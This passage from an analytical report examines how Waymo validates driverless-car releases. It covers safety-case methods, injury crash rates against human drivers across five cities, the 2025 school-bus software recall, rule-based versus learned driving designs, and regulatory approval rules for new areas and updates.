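| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each written requirement |
| Collision avoidance | Emergencies that other road users cause, compared with a model of an attentive, sober driver |
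| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios and rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Performance in foreseeable situations that could seriously injure someone |
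| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and actual behaviour, with deadlines for closing them |
| Field safety | Problems that appear in service, with the power to suspend it |

Each method has an owner inside the company who proposes targets and reports results. A steering committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation based on these reports. The Safety Board, made up of executives from safety, engineering and product, approves the targets in advance and later decides whether to release the system.

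The Board can also limit a release by excluding conditions such as dense fog, spreading the rollout over time, capping the fleet's total mileage and dividing that mileage among cities. For instance, if two cities are both within the approved range of rainfall but one gets much more rain, Waymo could allow fewer miles in the rainier one.

A mileage cap limits harm even when the miles driven under it provide little evidence of safety. Suppose the first phase in Atlanta allowed 500,000 miles. At the local human crash rates that Waymo uses, human drivers would have about 0.1 serious-injury crashes over that distance and about 3.2 crashes with any injury. If Waymo's cars had neither, their true serious-injury crash rate could still be 27 times the human rate at 95% confidence. The result for all injury crashes would be more useful, because it would just about rule out a rate as high as the human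 one.

Outsiders can't tell how strict the procedure is, which is its main weakness. Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets and write that industry and regulators still have to agree on minimum benchmarks. No criterion formally outranks the others, so the final decision depends on judgement, although Favarò and colleagues say that single events have blocked whole releases. A separate team writes the safety case and looks for flaws in the process, but that team also works for Waymo.

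### What 271 million driverless miles show

On its safety website, Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. Through June 2026, it reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death and 82% fewer with any injury, regardless of who was at fault. The serious-injury counts below are calculated from the published rates and percentages.

| Area | Million miles | Serious-injury crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's serious-injury crashes | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers |
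|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | about 9 | 1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | about 32 | 2 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | about 10 | 0 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | about 3.6 | 0 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | about 1.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 6.44 |

Waymo's record of zero serious-injury crashes in Atlanta is weak evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers there. If they were exactly as dangerous, they would still have a 15% chance of driving 8.6 million miles without such a crash. The figures for all injury crashes are much stronger evidence, because they imply about seven crashes where human drivers would have had about 56.

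The comparison group is all human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same counties, including drunk and tired ones. Waymo adjusts for where in each city its cars drive most, but not for time of day, and the human figures leave out freeways. Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, its own rate would still be about 74% lower than the human one. It doesn't correct the serious injury figures for underreporting, and this probably favours the human drivers.

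For a company planning to enter another city, consistency across areas may matter more than the total. Waymo's injury rate varies by a factor of less than two between the five areas, while the human rate varies by a factor of more than three. Waymo beat human drivers in all five, but that supports only the claim that it would beat them in at least 55% of cities, with 95% confidence. Even this assumes a random sample of cities, whereas Waymo chose the five areas, and none gets much snow. Quartz also reports that analysts caution that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads.

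Waymo says that these results are a check after release, and that the safety case must establish before release whether a system is safe enough. A good average also doesn't show that a system drives safely in every situation. On 23 January 2026, one of Waymo's cars hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the child had minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. NHTSA is also investigating whether the car should have been driving differently near a school at that hour.

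### The check that could have caught the school-bus fault

The school bus problem came to light in Atlanta and Austin, two of Waymo's newer cities, but Waymo traced it to a software update. Its cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), an update released on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped correctly for a school bus, calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

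The release had reached most of the fleet by mid-September, and the first known violation followed on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October. Waymo began installing a fix on 5 November and finished on 17 November. It decided to issue a recall on 2 December. Nobody was hit, so crash statistics would not have revealed the fault.

A test of the whole encounter with a stopped school bus probably would have caught the fault. The car still stopped correctly, so a test that ended at that point would have missed it. The car has to stay still for as long as the bus's signals are on, even if the bus waits a long time or other traffic moves around it. If the fault appeared in one encounter in 1,000, then 3,000 independent simulated encounters would have had a 95% chance of showing it at least once. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so it should have had enough recordings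 to replay through each new release. Replay would have worked only if it reproduced the faulty prediction, but a stationary bus is easier to simulate than busy traffic.

The staged rollout didn't catch the fault before most cars had the new software. Waymo could also have arranged to receive footage from the bus cameras that Austin's school district uses to record violations. The district had counted 19 violations by the time of the recall, while Waymo's report lists 12 citations related to the fault across all its cities.

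The update didn't end the violations. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) describes a letter in which the district reported five violations in November, after Waymo had made changes. Some may have involved cars that had not yet received the fix. By late January the count in Austin was 23.

One of the later cases had a different cause, a remote assistant's wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Better prediction software would not have prevented this. Waymo could have tested its assistants on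 recorded encounters, or programmed the car to stay stopped whenever its own sensors detected active signals.

Five human drivers also passed the same bus. The law requires every driver to stop, even if Waymo's cars are better than human drivers around school buses, as the company has said.

Waymo could also have reduced the risk by narrowing the domain. The district asked it to keep its cars off the roads while children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo declined because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo was more willing to restrict its service after two faults in 2026. One caused cars to slow down for flooded lanes on faster roads but then drive into them. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy, NHTSA reports.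 The other could take cars into closed freeway construction zones at speed, and Waymo told NHTSA that it had restricted freeway driving.

It is still unclear whether the school-bus fix worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the recorded incidents happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

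### Learned driving or explicit rules

Developers disagree about how to build a driving system that can move between cities. Hawke and colleagues at Wayve expect a learned system to transfer with relative ease if its internal representation generalises, and they call this a revolution that no classical system can match. Classical systems depend on hand-built maps and rules, and engineers may have to revise both for each new place.

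Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, take the opposite view of how to prove safety in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They want a death rate of one per billion hours, which they estimate would take some 30 billion miles to demonstrate on the road. Any change to the planning software would require the same distance again. They propose explicit rules instead, under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The best known sets the minimum distance to the car ahead:

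$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's reaction time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at up to $a$ until it reacts and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, while the front car brakes at up to $b_{\max}$. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

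Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, $a = 2$, $b_{\min} = 4$ and $b_{\max} = 8$ m/s². The rear car has to stay about 26 metres behind. If a wet road halves the rear car's braking, but the front car has better tyres and can still brake at 8 m/s², the distance rises to about 58 metres. The formula is the same in every city, but somebody has to choose the numbers. Cautious assumptions, such as weak braking by the rear car, make driving safer but leave gaps that other drivers keep cutting into, and there is no obvious right choice.

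Webb and colleagues make this criticism of such rules in general, and add that the values get harder to agree on as the domain grows. They also object that some of these methods concentrate on avoiding blame and don't fully cover what a car should do when somebody else drives badly. Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack*, sympathise with the approach but want more expressive rules. Under Britain's Highway Code, for example, an overtaking driver should move back to the left as soon as possible without cutting in, which is hard to turn into a formula. Their planner uses a network to propose a path and a mathematical solver to enforce the constraints, which are no longer guaranteed to hold if the solver doesn't finish in time.

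The newest evidence for learned driving comes from tours with a safety driver on board. In 2025, Wayve set out to drive in 500 cities this way, and by its own account covered 90 in 90 days. This is impressive evidence that one model can cope with many road layouts, but it does little to show that the model would be safe without the safety driver. Even at 100 miles per city, 90 cities would come to only 9,000 miles, whereas human drivers in Atlanta have an injury crash about once in 155,000 miles. A count of the safety driver's interventions, with their causes, would be more informative than the number of cities.

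On the other side, *ROSE-Drive*'s hand-designed skills made two learned drivers more successful in simulation. Waymo's record also comes from a system in which a separate layer checks the learned planner, but Waymo has not run a comparable fleet without that layer, so we can't tell from its record how much the layer contributes.

The school-bus fault partly supports both sides. Waymo had built in a preference for not blocking buses, and a change in prediction caused that preference to produce a violation. This is the kind of interaction between parts that Hawke and colleagues warn about. The remedy, however, was an explicit rule that staying still for an active school bus takes priority over getting out of its way. A distance formula would not have helped, since the cars could pass the bus without coming too close to anything.

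The two camps are closer in practice than their slogans suggest. Hawke and colleagues also expect developers to surround the network with simple, checkable methods that prevent specific kinds of harm. They leave open how a developer could quickly revalidate a learned driver after a change, which a company entering a new city needs to know whichever design it uses.

### Who has to approve a new city or an update

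Regulators differ mainly in whether they look at a system before or after it enters service.

| Rules | Is fresh approval necessary for a new area? | Is fresh approval necessary for a software update? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | Not for each city | Yes, if the update affects what the authority approved |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, fully automated vehicles | Yes, if the area is outside the approved domain; local permission may also be necessary | Yes, if the update affects what the authority approved |
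| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Yes, if the area is outside the authorised locations | Depends on the terms of the authorisation |
| US federal law | No | No |
| California | Yes, if the approved domain changes | Generally only if the update changes what the permit covers |

The UN's vehicle forum writes technical regulations that European countries, Japan and many others apply, though the United States does not. Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane and speed on motorway-type roads. Another regulation, on software updates, requires the manufacturer to assess each update and to apply for an extension of the approval if the update affects it. The forum has also been preparing a broader regulation for automated driving, based on a safety case and in-service monitoring, with a vote planned for June 2026.

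The EU has its own regulation for driverless vehicles. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that both Regulation 157 and the EU rules define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. Only the EU rules tie the acceptable risk to the system's operational design domain. This matters in a new city because a car can be safer than the average driver nationwide but less safe than local drivers on the streets it will use. Member states keep control over local transport services, so EU approval alone doesn't allow driverless taxis to operate in a city.

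The UK's Automated Vehicles Act requires automated vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That standard excludes drunk and tired drivers, whom Waymo's comparison group includes. An authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the vehicle may drive itself. The government plans to have the full system in force in 2027, and a separate permit scheme allows passenger services in particular areas before then.

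In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts mainly through crash reports, investigations and recalls. States decide whether driverless cars may operate. California's motor vehicle department approves the domain in which each developer's cars may drive. It approved an expanded domain for Waymo on 21 November 2025, and a Waymo filing to the state's transport-service regulator includes the map. An update like the one of August 2025, which changed the software's predictions but not the map, would not normally require an amendment to the approved domain.

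Texas doesn't let its cities make their own rules for automated vehicles. Austin's school district could record violations, report them to the police and ask Waymo to keep away during school hours. When Waymo declined, the district had no permit to withdraw, and said it was exploring legal action.
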